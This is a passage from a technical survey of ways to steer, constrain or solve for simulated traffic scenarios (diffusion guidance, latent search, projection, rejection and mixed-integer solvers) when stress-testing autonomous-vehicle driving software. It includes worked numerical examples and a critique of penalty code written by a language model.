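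The collision results are much weaker than the off-road results. At both roundabouts, collisions rose slightly with either method. They may have risen because cars that DJINN had sent over the kerb, where they could hit nobody, were now back in traffic. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, and Liang and colleagues give no error ranges for the traffic results. Much lower rates are possible. CriticSMC, an older method that guides sampling with a learned critic, kept collisions below 0.1% at the last three locations, but its trajectories were further from the recordings.

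The predictions also became less varied. At the merge, the measure of how far apart the six samples end up fell from 2.48 to 2.35. Some of the lost variety was presumably off-road driving, which was not worth keeping. All these predictions continue ordinary traffic for three seconds, so they don't show how MBM++ would behave when a tester also pushes an attacker towards the vehicle under test.

### What it costs to change a rule

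Lowering the maximum braking in a vehicle model from 8 to 6 m/s² requires changing only one number, although a network trained with the old limit may fit traffic a little worse until it is retrained. Most other changes take longer. Adding a penalty or reward requires another round of training. Adding a safety rule to NeuralNDE requires generating new examples, retraining the safety mapping network and recalibrating the crash probabilities.

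MBM++ mainly reduces the number of weights that change, but training still takes days. Training DJINN took 144 hours on one graphics processor, and training the small module took another 72 hours on two newer ones. At that rate, training modules for ten versions of a rule, one after another, would take a month. The rule also has to be quick to compute, because the program evaluates it at each of the 200 sampling steps.

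The extra training also doesn't guarantee that the rule holds. Liang and colleagues say that some violations may remain because their method never projects a sample onto the set of permitted trajectories. The 0.44% violation rate is per trajectory, so the rate per scene can be higher when a scene has several vehicles. If failures were independent, 4.3% of scenes with ten vehicles would contain at least one vehicle off the road, and a monitor would have to reject about 430 of every 10,000.

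## Steering a trained generator towards a rule

MBM++ needs days of training for each new rule. Trying several rules in an afternoon requires a method that doesn't change the network's weights. Guidance nudges a diffusion model's sample towards the rule at every denoising step. Latent search looks for a latent vector, or starting noise, from which the unchanged generator produces a scenario that obeys the rule. Both methods need a differentiable score, and neither guarantees that the finished scenario obeys the rule.

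### Guidance, one denoising step at a time

At noise level $k$, the network looks at the noisy scenario $x_k$ and estimates the finished one, $\hat x_0$. A program scores this estimate with a penalty $J$, which is low when the scenario obeys the rule, and computes the gradient of the penalty. The sampler then takes its usual step to level $k-1$, shifted against the gradient:

$$x_{k-1} = \mu_\theta(x_k,k,c) - \sigma_k^2\,g_k + \sigma_k z, \qquad g_k = \nabla_{x_k} J\bigl(\hat x_0(x_k,k,c)\bigr).$$

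Here $c$ is the context, such as the map and the traffic so far. $\mu_\theta$ is the average result of the step without guidance, a weighted sum of $x_k$ and $\hat x_0$. The sampler adds fresh random noise $z$ at each step, and $\sigma_k$ sets its size. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Conditional Diffusion for Realistic and Controllable Visual Traffic Scenario Generation*, use this form of guidance. (They are a different team from the one behind RiskFlow.)

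Suppose the scenario is a single number, the gap at a cut-in, and the test requires a gap of at most 10 metres. The penalty for larger gaps is $0.05\,(\text{gap}-10)^2$, and we assume that moving the noisy gap by a metre moves the estimate by a metre. Early on, the estimate is 16 metres and $\sigma_k$ is 2 metres. The gradient is 0.6, so guidance shortens the gap by 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 metres. Later, the estimate is 12 metres and $\sigma_k$ is 0.5 metres. The gradient is now 0.2, so guidance shortens the gap by only 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 metres. Most of the steering therefore happens while the noise is strong, when the estimate is least reliable.

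The factor $\sigma_k^2$ follows from weighting the model's distribution $p(x)$ by $e^{-J(x)}$, which makes scenarios with a higher $J$ less likely. The model draws its next step from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_\theta$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$. Multiplying that distribution by $e^{-J}$, with $J$ approximated as linear, shifts its mean by $-\sigma_k^2 g_k$ and leaves its variance unchanged.

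This also explains why the weight on the penalty is hard to choose. Suppose 1 in 1,000 unguided scenarios contains the cut-in and has $J=0$, while the rest have $J=3$. With a weight of 1, the factor $e^{-J}$ raises the share of cut-ins to only about 2%. Raising it to half takes a weight of 2.3, or 4.6 if the cut-in occurs once in a million scenarios. The right weight depends on how rare the behaviour is in that scene, which the tester usually doesn't know.

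### CTG and signal temporal logic

*Guided Conditional Diffusion for Controllable Traffic Simulation* (Zhong, Rempe and colleagues, 2022) applies guidance to traffic with a method called CTG. The score is the robustness of a rule written in signal temporal logic. Higher robustness is better, so CTG increases it by moving in the direction of the gradient. Guidance adjusts accelerations and yaw rates, and a vehicle model keeps the motion consistent.

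Unlike the formula above, CTG scores the partly denoised $\mu_\theta$ rather than the clean estimate. It can also take several gradient steps per denoising step, but it clips their total effect so that guidance can't overwhelm the model. It also guides several samples at once and keeps the one with the best score.

The test simulated 100 scenes from nuScenes for 20 seconds each, with every vehicle following a newly generated plan every half second. The table compares plain samples from the diffusion model with the full method. The violation measures have different units, so they are comparable only within a row. Realism error is the distance between the simulated and recorded distributions of acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).

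| Rule | Violation | Realism error | Vehicles that crash or leave the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to a speed limit | 1.380 → 0.019 | 0.396 → 0.359 | 30% → 17% |
| Drive at half the recorded speed | 2.662 → 0.150 | 0.396 → 0.855 | 30% → 18% |
| Avoid collisions | 0.172 → 0.040 | 0.396 → 0.569 | 30% → 27% |
| Stay on the road | 0.369 → 0.341 | 0.396 → 0.501 | 30% → 46% |
| Reach a given point | 7.052 → 1.943 | 0.396 → 0.564 | 30% → 39% |

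The speed limit was set at the 75th percentile of the speeds in each scene, so most of the traffic already obeyed it, and all the results improved. Steering towards the road rule barely reduced violations of that rule, and the share of vehicles that crashed or left the road rose by half. The rule covers only the road edge, so a vehicle can satisfy it by steering into another car.

Further runs with the speed limit tested the effects of different parts of the method. Keeping the best of several unguided samples reduced the violation only from 1.38 to 1.33, because none of them was close to obeying the rule. Guidance alone reduced it to 0.039. Raising the number of gradient steps from one to three reduced the violation from 0.019 to 0.016 but increased realism error from 0.36 to 0.46 and the failure rate from 16% to 20%. Without the vehicle model, realism error was above 3 and most vehicles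 crashed or left the road.

### CTG++ and penalties written by a language model

CTG generates each vehicle's motion separately, so a car may fail to respond when the one ahead slows down. Its successor, CTG++, generates all the vehicles' motions together (Zhong, Rempe and colleagues, 2023, *Language-Guided Traffic Simulation via Scene-Level Diffusion*). When one vehicle had to stay 10 to 30 metres from another, both methods satisfied the rule, but 17% of vehicles crashed or left the road with CTG++, compared with 34% with CTG.

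CTG++ also lets the user state the rule in English. It sends GPT-4 the user's sentence, two worked examples and a list of helper functions, such as one that converts positions into another vehicle's coordinates. GPT-4 returns a short program that computes the penalty, and guidance uses the penalty's gradient. Because GPT-4 never generates a trajectory, the method does not need training data that pairs traffic with descriptions. An engineer can also read the program before using it.

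The program that a language model writes for a rule is worth reading. Zhong and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a program that would make vehicle 1 cut in ahead of vehicle 2 if vehicle 1 was behind and in the lane to the left. The program penalised vehicle 1 for being behind but did not require it to move sideways, so vehicle 1 could bring the penalty to zero by overtaking in its own lane.

Zhong and colleagues point out that error, but the printed program seems to contain another. Under the sign convention in the prompt's example, it checks whether vehicle 1 is on the *right*. For a car on the left, the penalty is zero from the start, so guidance would have no effect.

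The paper also includes a collision penalty written by the older GPT-3.5 and describes it as correct. As printed, the penalty is positive only when the two vehicles are less than 2 metres apart, so minimising it would keep them from colliding.

Language models have become much better at programming since 2023, but this kind of mistake is easy to miss because the program runs without errors and the traffic looks normal. A quick precaution is to test the penalty on a few hand-made trajectories before using it. For the cut-in, one trajectory could merge ahead of vehicle 2, one could merge behind it and one could overtake without merging. Only the first should score near zero. Zhong and colleagues suggest giving the simulation results back to the language model so that it can repair its code, but CTG++ doesn't do this.

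### Guidance in 2026

Current methods mostly keep the basic recipe and change where the push acts, when it acts and on whom. In E2E-CDiff, the method of Li and colleagues, the diffusion model controls the background vehicle most likely to meet the vehicle under test. It generates throttle, steering and braking directly. The penalty is a weighted sum,

$$J = w_{\text{speed}}J_{\text{speed}} + w_{\text{area}}J_{\text{area}} + w_{\text{coll}}J_{\text{coll}},$$

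with terms for a target speed, the road area and collisions. For ordinary traffic, the collision term penalises closeness. For an attack, its sign flips, but only once the two vehicles are within a trigger distance, so the attacker drives normally until then. Against a rule-based driving system called PDM-Lite, this raised the number of collisions from 5.68 to 20.77 per kilometre.

The guidance terms can work better together than alone. In ordinary traffic, the controlled vehicle spent 7.3% of its time off the road without guidance, 3.5% with the road term alone and 1.3% with all three terms. But the test covered only ten routes, and the results varied by one to three percentage points.

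*Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (Phoolari, Kara and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do guidance with much less computation. The method compresses each vehicle's planned accelerations and yaw rates into 32 numbers and runs the diffusion on those. Sampling starts near the output of a separate prediction model instead of from pure noise, so five denoising steps are enough. The gradient adjusts the estimated clean plan directly, which avoids differentiating through the large network. On Waymo scenes, guidance towards safer traffic reduced the share of vehicles that collided from 4.8% to 4.0%, but increased the time to compute each new plan from 91 to 129 milliseconds.

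Guidance made the traffic less realistic, and the effect was larger with more denoising steps. It raised realism error from 0.46 to 0.51 with 5 steps, and from 0.50 to 0.69 with 25, probably because each extra step added another push of the same size. A tester who changes the number of steps will probably need to adjust the guidance weights too.

*CounterScene* (Jing, Hao and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on timing. Its guidance is weak in the early denoising steps, while the trajectories are still taking shape, and stronger towards the end. Suppose the attacker and the vehicle under test would reach a crossing 2 seconds apart. From halfway through the denoising, guidance aims for a gap that shrinks from 1 second to half a second when three quarters of the steps are done, and to zero at the end. The guidance acts only on the attacker, and the model generates the other vehicles' responses.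 In long simulations, this method produced collisions in 22.7% of cases, compared with 12.3% for the strongest rival method, and its trajectories stayed closer to the recordings.

### Searching the latent vector

Latent search changes only the latent vector $z$ that the model starts from, whereas guidance changes the sample during generation. Latent search is appealing because the trained model generates every candidate by itself.

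In *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021) steered a trained generator before diffusion models were used in traffic simulation. Their method, STRIVE, uses a variational autoencoder with a separate latent vector for each vehicle. It starts from a recorded scene, finds latent vectors that reproduce it, and adjusts them until another vehicle hits the vehicle under test. The real driving software is often not differentiable, so STRIVE also fits a latent vector whose decoded motion imitates the software's.

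STRIVE gives each vehicle a weight that falls exponentially with its distance from the vehicle under test, instead of choosing the attacker in advance. If car A comes within 3 metres and car B within 6, and we consider only those moments, A gets a weight of $e^{-3}/(e^{-3}+e^{-6})$, or about 95%, so the collision objective acts mainly on A.

A second objective keeps the traffic plausible by penalising latent vectors that are improbable under the model. Applying this penalty equally to every vehicle made it hard to produce any crash, because the training data contained none. STRIVE therefore weakens the penalty for the likely attacker. In the example, 5% of the penalty applies to A and 95% to B.

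STRIVE raised the collision rate of a rule-based driving system from 1.2% to 27.4% in scenes selected for their potential to produce a crash. Generating a scenario with ten vehicles took 6 to 7 minutes. The team balanced the objectives by hand, adjusting their weights after looking at a few generated scenarios.

### STRELGen: rules about who is near whom

Signal temporal logic becomes awkward when a rule applies to *any* vehicle and *any* pedestrian. With ten vehicles and five pedestrians, a rule about dangerous closeness has to cover 50 pairs. STRELGen, the method introduced in *Guiding Neuro-Symbolic Scenario Generation with Spatio-Temporal Logic* (Bonin, Giacomarra and colleagues, 2026), uses the spatial logic STREL, which lets users state such a rule once.

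STREL describes each moment of a scene as a graph. The road users are its nodes, and an edge connects two of them if they can interact. The edges can represent closeness or visibility. In one example, a motorcyclist can see the car ahead but not the pedestrian hidden behind it, so no edge connects the motorcyclist to the pedestrian. STREL keeps the time operators "always", "eventually" and "until", and adds operators for space:

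- **Reach** holds at a node if a path of permitted length leads from it to a node with some property, and every node before the end has another given property.
- **Escape** holds if a path through nodes with a given property leads far enough away.
- "Somewhere", "everywhere" and "surrounded by" are combinations of these.

Ordinary STREL can't give a useful robustness value to a statement such as "this node is a pedestrian", because it is either true or false. Bonin and colleagues therefore give each type of road user a colour. A condition can apply only to certain colours, and nodes of any other colour get a robustness of minus infinity. Nodes of the right colour keep their ordinary robustness, such as how far their speed exceeds a threshold. The program also skips paths through the wrong colours, which saves computing time.

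The rule "at some time, a fast vehicle comes near a moving pedestrian or cyclist" then reads

$$\mathbf{F}_{[0,T]}\left[\text{Fast}^{\text{vehicle}}\ \mathbf{R}_{[0,d]}\ \text{Moving}^{\text{pedestrian, bike}}\right],$$

where $\mathbf{R}$ is the reach operator and $d$ the distance limit. Suppose "fast" means between 10 and 20 m/s. A car at 14 m/s satisfies this by 4 m/s. A pedestrian within range who walks at 1.4 m/s satisfies "moving" by 1.4. The robustness is the smaller margin, 1.4, so an optimiser could increase it by making the pedestrian run.

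This definition uses the distance limit as a filter. Under a literal reading, with a limit of 5 metres, moving a pedestrian from 20 metres away to 6 does not improve the score. A search that starts with every pedestrian out of range may therefore have no useful gradient to follow.

The generator $G$ is a diffusion model that turns a given starting noise $z$ into exactly one scenario. STRELGen adjusts $z$ to maximise

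$$\rho(G(z)) - \lambda\,\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z\rVert^2.$$

The first term is the robustness. STREL computes one value per road user. For a dangerous event, the method uses a smooth version of the largest value, because one dangerous vehicle is enough. For a rule that everyone must obey, it uses the smallest. The second term penalises unlikely starting noise, since the logarithm of a standard normal density is $-\frac12\lVert z\rVert^2$ plus a constant. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms. After a fixed number of gradient steps, the program keeps the scenario if its robustness is positive. Otherwise it draws new starting noise and begins again.

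The penalty discourages large values of $z$ but not small ones. If $z$ is ordinary random noise with 2,000 entries, $\frac12\lVert z\rVert^2$ is almost always between 900 and 1,100. A vector of zeros has a lower penalty, although the model would practically never receive one as input. A tester should therefore check that the final $z$ has a length typical of random noise, not just a small penalty.

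In the experiments, the share of scenarios with the requested property rose from about 13.6% without steering to 100%. This is partly due to the restart rule, because the program returns only scenarios that pass. Drawing unsteered samples until one passed would also reach 100%, and at a 13.6% pass rate it would take about seven draws on average. The number of restarts and gradient steps per accepted scenario would be a better measure of how much the search helps.

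The evidence is also narrow. Bonin and colleagues selected three scenes from Argoverse 2, a large public data set, favouring scenes with many road users or many types of them. They tested one property in each, with 30 samples per configuration. These are the numbers of "potential collisions", which they define as a vehicle coming within 0.9 metres of another road user:

| Requested property | Without steering | With STRELGen |
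|---|---|---|
| Fast vehicle near a pedestrian or cyclist | 0 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| Fast vehicle close behind a slow one | 5 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Fast car surrounded by slow cars | 0 of 30 | 7 of 30 |

With 30 samples, 7 potential collisions are compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 41%. The count also depends on how a potential collision is defined. Elsewhere, the paper measures distances between the centres of road users. If the 0.9-metre threshold is also measured this way, two cars that close already overlap deeply, while a rear-end collision with centres 4 metres apart wouldn't count.

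No scene included a vehicle under test. The model generated all the motion together, so the results don't show whether driving software would have braked in time. Bonin and colleagues judged realism mainly by looking at the trajectories and found that the penalty on $z$ was enough without extra rules for smooth driving. STRELGen's main contribution so far is a readable way to ask for a dangerous arrangement of road users.

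### How steering fails

**Weights that suit one type of scenario fail in another.** Jing and colleagues score the danger of a crossing by adding half a second to the difference in arrival times and dividing the relative speed by the result. For a car following another, they divide closing speed by distance. Two cars that meet at a relative speed of 10 m/s and arrive 1.5 seconds apart score 5, while a car closing at 5 m/s from 10 metres scores 0.5. These scores have different units, so they can't be compared. CounterScene sets the guidance weight according to the type of conflict and the size of the risk. If a tester uses one weight for everything, the attackers at junctions will typically drive wildly while those on motorways hardly change. An average over the whole batch can hide this, so success and realism need separate figures for each type of scenario.

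**The traffic drifts away from real driving.** Phoolari and colleagues let an attacker pursue the vehicle under test in 100 scenes and increased the strength of the pursuit together with the gradient step size:

| Pursuit weight | Step size | Collisions with the vehicle under test | Attacker off the road | Realism error | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 18.9% | 2.8% | 0.53 | 4.2 m/s |
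| 30 | 0.07 | 33.6% | 3.9% | 0.58 | 6.1 m/s |
| 60 | 0.10 | 47.8% | 5.8% | 0.66 | 7.8 m/s |

Every setting that produced more crashes also produced less realistic driving. The last row would look best if judged only by collision rate. The loss of realism shows up in accelerations, jerk and road departures, so a tester should compare their distributions with those of unsteered samples from the same scenes. Jing and colleagues argue that much of this trade-off comes from pushing the wrong vehicle or ignoring how other vehicles respond. Their results partly support this, but still show a trade-off.

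Too many targets can also make the output unrealistic. In *AnchorDrive* (2026), a language model drafts the trajectories and a diffusion model then improves them. If the diffusion model has to match the draft at every time step, it reproduces the draft's mistakes, such as a car crossing the road edge. The system therefore fixes only a few anchor points and leaves the diffusion model free between them. If the guided output closely matches the draft, including its faults, the tester has probably fixed too many points.

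**A scenario can have a low penalty and still break the rule.** Many penalties average the violation over time. Suppose a car exceeds the speed limit by 3 m/s for half a second in an 8-second scenario. Its average excess is only 0.19 m/s, so the optimiser has little left to reduce, but the car has broken the rule "always below the limit". The wrongly written cut-in program is worse, because its penalty is exactly zero for the wrong manoeuvre. To catch either problem, a separate monitor has to check the finished scenario against the exact rule, using code that doesn't share the penalty's formula. If the monitor rejects many scenarios with low penalties, that suggests the penalty is poorly designed.

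**Two terms cancel.** Suppose the attack term penalises gaps above 5 metres, while a safe-distance term that should have applied only to background traffic penalises gaps below 12 metres. If both penalties grow with the square of the violation and have equal weights, the optimiser settles at 8.5 metres, where the gradients are equal and opposite. The search appears to have finished, but it satisfies neither rule. In the simulation, the attacker might approach the vehicle under test and then stay near it. Recording each term's gradient separately reveals the conflict, because the individual gradients are large while their sum is close to zero. More gradient steps won't help. The tester has to remove one term, restrict it to other vehicles or decide which has priority.

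### When steering is enough

Steering suits exploratory search, which aims to find situations nobody has thought of. A failed sample wastes only computing time. CTG++ took about a minute per scenario, so if a monitor rejected a fifth of them, 1,000 usable scenarios would take about 21 hours on one machine. Varied output is welcome, and engineers will examine the interesting crashes anyway. Steering is also a quick way to try out a rule before training it into a model, which takes days.

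Guidance makes violations less likely but doesn't rule them out, so it isn't enough when a single violation would invalidate the test, or when the test needs an exact value, such as a time to collision of 1.5 seconds at the lane line. Projection, by contrast, moves a sample onto the permitted set. Finding no crash in the steered samples also proves little. The driving software may be safe, but the guidance weights may be too low or the gradient may not have led towards a crash.

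Crash rates in steered scenarios do not directly measure crash rates on the road. The increase from 5.68 to 20.77 collisions per kilometre came from changing the attacker's objective while testing the same driving software.

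## Enforcing rules exactly and rejecting what fails

When no violations are acceptable, the tester has three options. The first is to generate scenarios and discard those that break the rule. The second is projection, which moves each scenario to the nearest one that obeys the rule. The third is to have a solver compute the motion from the rule, without a learned generator.

### Discarding what fails

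Rejection leaves the generator unchanged. A monitor checks each finished scenario, and the tester keeps the ones that pass. If a share $p$ of scenarios passes, the first success takes $1/p$ tries on average. That is about 7 tries at the 13.6% pass rate of STRELGen's unsteered scenarios, and 10,000 tries for a property that occurs once in 10,000 scenarios. At a minute per scenario, the first search takes about seven minutes and the second about seven days.

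Some searches take much longer than the average. The chance that $n$ tries all fail is $(1-p)^n$, so a 95% chance of at least one success requires roughly $3/p$ tries. That is 21 tries when $p$ is 13.6% and about 30,000 when $p$ is one in 10,000. By the same formula, a tester who sees no success in 1,000 tries can conclude that $p$ is probably below 0.3%, but not that it is zero.

Rejection wastes runs, but it preserves the relative frequencies of the permitted scenarios. If one kind of cut-in was twice as common as another among the permitted scenarios, it still is after rejection. Guidance and projection can change these frequencies.

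Rejection takes few tries for rules that most traffic obeys anyway, at least in small scenes. Liang and colleagues measured an off-road rate of 8.12% for DJINN at the German merge, so a single vehicle takes 1.09 tries on average. A scene with ten vehicles passes only if all ten do. If they fail independently, 43% of scenes pass, and getting one that passes takes 2.3 tries on average. At the German roundabout, where the off-road rate was 22.03%, a scene with ten vehicles takes 12 tries and one with twenty takes about 145.

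The average pass rate can also hide large differences between starting scenes. Suppose half of the scenes produce the wanted behaviour in 20% of samples and the other half in 0.1%. The overall rate is about 10%, or one accepted scenario per ten tries, but a scene from the difficult half needs about 1,000 tries on average. If the tester keeps whatever passes, about 99.5% of the accepted scenarios will come from the easy half. A fixed quota for each starting scene prevents this imbalance but requires many more runs.

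Rejection can't produce an exact value either. Almost no sample has a time to collision of exactly 1.5 seconds, so the tester has to accept a range, such as 1.45 to 1.55 seconds. Halving the range roughly doubles the number of samples needed.

### Moving a sample onto the permitted set

Projection makes the smallest change to a failed scenario that satisfies the rule. For a limit on a single number, this means clipping. If the rule allows a gap of at most 10 metres, gaps of 12 and 17 metres both become 10. Projected scenarios therefore pile up at the limit, whereas rejection would preserve the spread of generated gaps below it.

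Most traffic rules are harder to enforce by projection. Liang and colleagues designed MBM++ on the assumption that projection isn't feasible for the rules they care about. Often only a loss is available, and it doesn't describe the set of permitted scenarios. Projection is particularly awkward for avoiding collisions. If a generated car overlaps a parked one, the nearest free position may be on the pavement or in the oncoming lane, and a shift of a few centimetres can change which is nearer.

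Li, Liang and colleagues (2026; not the Li teams behind RiskFlow and E2E-CDiff) use projection for the opposite purpose in *CCFM*, to make an attacker hit the vehicle under test. Their generator is a flow-matching model that produces accelerations and yaw rates. Twice a second, a program scores every other vehicle as a possible attacker for four types of collision. The score averages three parts: how close the vehicle is, how well its position and heading suit the collision type, and how well its lane suits that type. For a vehicle in the same lane, for example, the lane part is 0.95 for a rear-end collision and 0.05 for each other type.

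The chosen type sets three constraints on the planned moment of impact. The contact constraint says which points of the two vehicles must meet, such as both fronts in a head-on collision. The other two are as follows, with the heading limits converted to degrees:

| Collision type | Angle between headings | Minimum closing speed |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 0 to 18° | 2 m/s |
| Side | 80 to 100° | 1 m/s |
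| Cut-in | 14 to 45° | 4 m/s |
| Head-on | 162 to 180° | 7 m/s |

The program estimates when the vehicles would be closest if both kept their current velocities. It then limits the planned impact to between 0.5 and 1 second ahead. A vehicle model turns the attacker's controls $a$ into motion, and the program computes three errors $h$, one per constraint. Each is meant to be zero once its constraint holds. The correction is a damped Gauss-Newton step:

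$$a \leftarrow a - \alpha J^\top\left(JJ^\top + \gamma I\right)^{-1} h.$$

The matrix $J$ records how much each control affects each error. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$, the formula gives the smallest change in the controls that would remove all three errors if the errors responded linearly. CCFM uses $\alpha = 0.8$ to avoid overshooting. The damping term, $\gamma = 10^{-4}$, keeps the calculation stable when two constraints respond to the controls in almost the same way.

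Suppose the attacker will be 1 metre short of the contact point in one second, and the program can change its acceleration separately in each half-second. An extra 1 m/s² in the first half-second moves the car 0.375 metres further by the end, because the added speed persists. The same change in the second half-second moves it only 0.125 metres further. A full step therefore adds 2.4 m/s² in the first half-second and 0.8 m/s² in the second, which closes the gap (0.9 + 0.1 = 1 metre). With $\alpha = 0.8$, the changes are 1.92 and 0.64 m/s², and 0.2 metres of the gap remain. The program then clips the controls to their permitted ranges, which can leave a larger error.

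CCFM applies this correction after each of the 20 steps from noise to finished controls. It then blends the corrected controls $a_{\text{proj}}$ with the initial noise $a_0$:

$$a_{\text{next}} = \lambda\,a_{\text{proj}} + (1-\lambda)\,a_0,$$

where $\lambda$ rises from 0.05 after the first step to 1 after the last. The blend puts the corrected sample back on a straight line between noise and data, where the network expects it from training. Without the blend, an early correction would make the sample jump away from the inputs the network knows. Halfway through, the sample is half correction and half noise, and at the end it is the correction alone.

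The network can undo a correction made before its last step. Zeng and colleagues first tried guidance inside a diffusion sampler, but the next denoising step pulled the edited vehicles back towards ordinary driving, so they now edit only the finished sample. CCFM also makes its final correction after the last network step.

Li and colleagues compared the plain model, the model with soft guidance and the model with projection, in 8-second simulations on nuScenes:

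| Method | Scenes with a collision | Off-road rate | Realism error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain flow matching | 8.2% | 2.3% | 0.77 |
| With soft guidance | 10.2% | 6.2% | 0.92 |
| With projection | 46.4% | 5.4% | 0.78 |

Projection more than doubled the off-road rate, which is the share of scenarios in which background traffic leaves the road. The attacker left the road in 10.0% of the scenarios that ended in a collision. The background traffic's acceleration and jerk stayed about as realistic as in the plain model.

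Guidance can probably reach a collision rate above 10.2%. The penalty used here follows SAFE-SIM, a guided diffusion method that reached 25.8% in the same paper's main comparison. Projection still produced far more collisions, but its advantage over rejection is smaller than one might expect. Rejection, which would keep only the plain model's collisions, would need about 12 simulations for each one, compared with 2.2 for projection. The plain model's collisions were also milder, with an average relative speed of 0.7 m/s, compared with 2.8 m/s for projection.

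### Why a hard constraint still gives 46.4%

Li and colleagues say their method guarantees precise collision control, but more than half of the scenes contain no collision. The constraints apply to the attacker's plan, whereas the collision rate measures what happens when the vehicle under test drives too.

The attacker aims at the predicted position of the vehicle under test within the next second. If that vehicle brakes or swerves, the contact point moves and the attacker has to plan again. The collision rate was 51.6% against a standard car-following model, 46.4% against a planner that follows the lane graph, and 36.1% against PDM, which explicitly avoids collisions.

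Some plans also have no solution. With an acceleration of 5 m/s², an attacker can end up only 2.5 metres ahead of or behind where it would otherwise be after one second, so no permitted controls will bring it to a contact point 6 metres away from there in that time. Li and colleagues report that, even in scenarios that ended in a collision, the contact constraint was physically unreachable in 29% of cases for rear-end targets and 73% for side impacts. For head-on targets, the required closing speed was unreachable in 39%. These attacks still succeeded because the attacker could get closer and plan again.

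The projection is also only approximate. CCFM takes a single damped step each time, so some error can remain after the last step, like the 0.2 metres in the example. Satisfying the rules exactly would require repeating the correction until the errors vanish, which is impossible when there is no solution.

Tighter requirements made collisions rarer. With the contact constraint alone, 51.6% of scenes contained a collision. Adding the heading constraint reduced this to 48.4%, and adding the closing speed constraint as well reduced it to 46.4%.

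CCFM also has less control over the type of collision when that type isn't chosen to suit the scene. When the program chose the type to suit the scene, 84.3% of collisions matched it. When Li and colleagues required a cut-in everywhere, 40.0% of scenes contained a collision, but only 4.6% of those collisions were cut-ins, or fewer than 2 in every 100 scenes. A tester who needs cut-ins should start from scenes where a car is already in a suitable lane, and check the collision type afterwards.

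A scene without a collision could mean that the vehicle under test escaped or that the attack never really happened. A tester can tell these apart by saving the three errors from every plan. If the errors were close to zero before the vehicle reacted, the vehicle probably escaped. The collisions are ambiguous too, because Li and colleagues didn't test which of them the vehicle could have avoided.

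### Computing the motion from a specification

A solver can treat every vehicle's motion as unknown and look for values that satisfy the rules, instead of correcting a generated scenario. *Generating Safety-Critical Test Scenarios for Motion Planning Algorithms of Autonomous Vehicles* (Klischat, 2023) describes a scenario as a sequence of phases, each with a list of conditions such as "vehicle 1 is behind vehicle 2" or "vehicle 3 is in the area where the lanes cross". The solver chooses the vehicles' starting states, their motion and when each phase changes to the next.

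This is a mixed-integer problem, because positions vary continuously while a phase is either active or not. Let $\alpha_k$ be 1 if a phase is active at time step $k$ and 0 otherwise. The condition that one vehicle stays more than $r$ metres behind another is then

$$s_{\text{front}}(k) - s_{\text{rear}}(k) > r - M(1-\alpha_k),$$

where $M$ is a very large number. With $r = 5$ and $M = 1{,}000$, the distance must exceed 5 metres while the phase is active. At other times it only has to exceed −995 metres, which it always does. The solver tries different settings of the on/off variables and discards whole groups of settings once it can show that none of them will work. Among the solutions that remain, it picks the one with the lowest cost, which here favours efficient motion.

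On a map with merging lanes, the program found a solution for 71 of 120 specifications, taking 0.21 seconds on average. Most of the others required an overtaking manoeuvre that no permitted motion could complete within 8.5 seconds. On a T-junction with six vehicles and 15 seconds, it solved all 557 specifications, in 2.29 seconds on average.

The 49 failures are also informative, because a mixed-integer solver that finishes without a solution has proved that none exists under the stated limits. When guidance or projection fails, a solution may still exist. Klischat also describes how to find the reason for a failure by first checking the rules without the vehicle dynamics. If the rules require vehicle 1 to be behind 2, 2 behind 3 and 3 behind 1, they contradict each other. If the rules are consistent but the full problem has no solution, the cars can't accelerate or brake hard enough in the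 time available.

The proof covers only the conditions in the equations. Klischat's lane condition applies to the centre of the vehicle, so a car 1.8 metres wide can stick out of its lane by 0.9 metres and still satisfy it. The solver enforces the conditions only every 0.25 seconds, so vehicles could collide between steps. It also prevents only the collisions that the specification forbids. A monitor must therefore still check the full vehicle outlines between steps.

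**Reachability analysis** rules out impossible motion before the search for a trajectory begins. A car travelling at 10 m/s that can brake at 7 m/s² and accelerate at 3 m/s² will be between 6.5 and 11.5 metres further on after one second. The program computes the set of reachable states for each vehicle, removes those that break a rule and continues from the rest. If no states are left, the specification has no solution. But many such calculations overestimate what a car can reach, so remaining states don't guarantee that a complete trajectory exists.

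*Scenario Factory 2.0* (Finkeldei, Thees and colleagues, 2025) combines both approaches in an open-source system built on CommonRoad, a format and toolset for traffic scenarios. Reachability analysis lets the system drop the on/off variables, which makes solving faster. The system can also handle rules that can't be written as linear inequalities. Another module computes which controls the surrounding vehicles may use at each moment, then searches within those ranges for a combination that makes the vehicle under test fail.

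### What is missing without a learned traffic model

A solver has no information about how people drive unless someone writes it into the problem. If the cost function favours efficiency, no driver will hesitate, brake a little late or drift within the lane, because such behaviour is penalised. The solver also returns only one solution per specification, so producing varied scenarios requires changing the cost function or the specification. The solution doesn't show how often the scenario would occur in real traffic.

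Finkeldei and colleagues acknowledge that synthesised scenarios can be precisely controlled but may lack realism. To address this, they simulate the scenario again with models of human drivers. In their example, a car ahead slows to turn right, and the time to collision is 2.42 seconds. To make the scenario more dangerous, the system changes the initial speed of the vehicle being tested, which reduces the time to collision to 0.17 seconds. A second simulation with driver models increases it to 0.87 seconds, which they describe as a compromise between realism and danger.

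However, the solver's guarantee no longer holds after the second simulation. If the specification had required a time to collision below 0.5 seconds, the more realistic version would fail it. When Finkeldei and colleagues simulated recorded traffic again in this way, the typical position error was about 10 metres in many scenarios, enough to break a rule about a 5-metre gap. Any check therefore has to come after the last step that changes the motion.

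### Solving again while the vehicle drives

A trajectory computed in advance can also fail to produce the intended situation if the vehicle under test drives differently than expected. Klischat's specifications can include this vehicle, but the program deletes it from the finished scenario so that the real software can take its place. If the software drives more slowly than the solver assumed, the attacker may cut in 40 metres ahead instead of 10.

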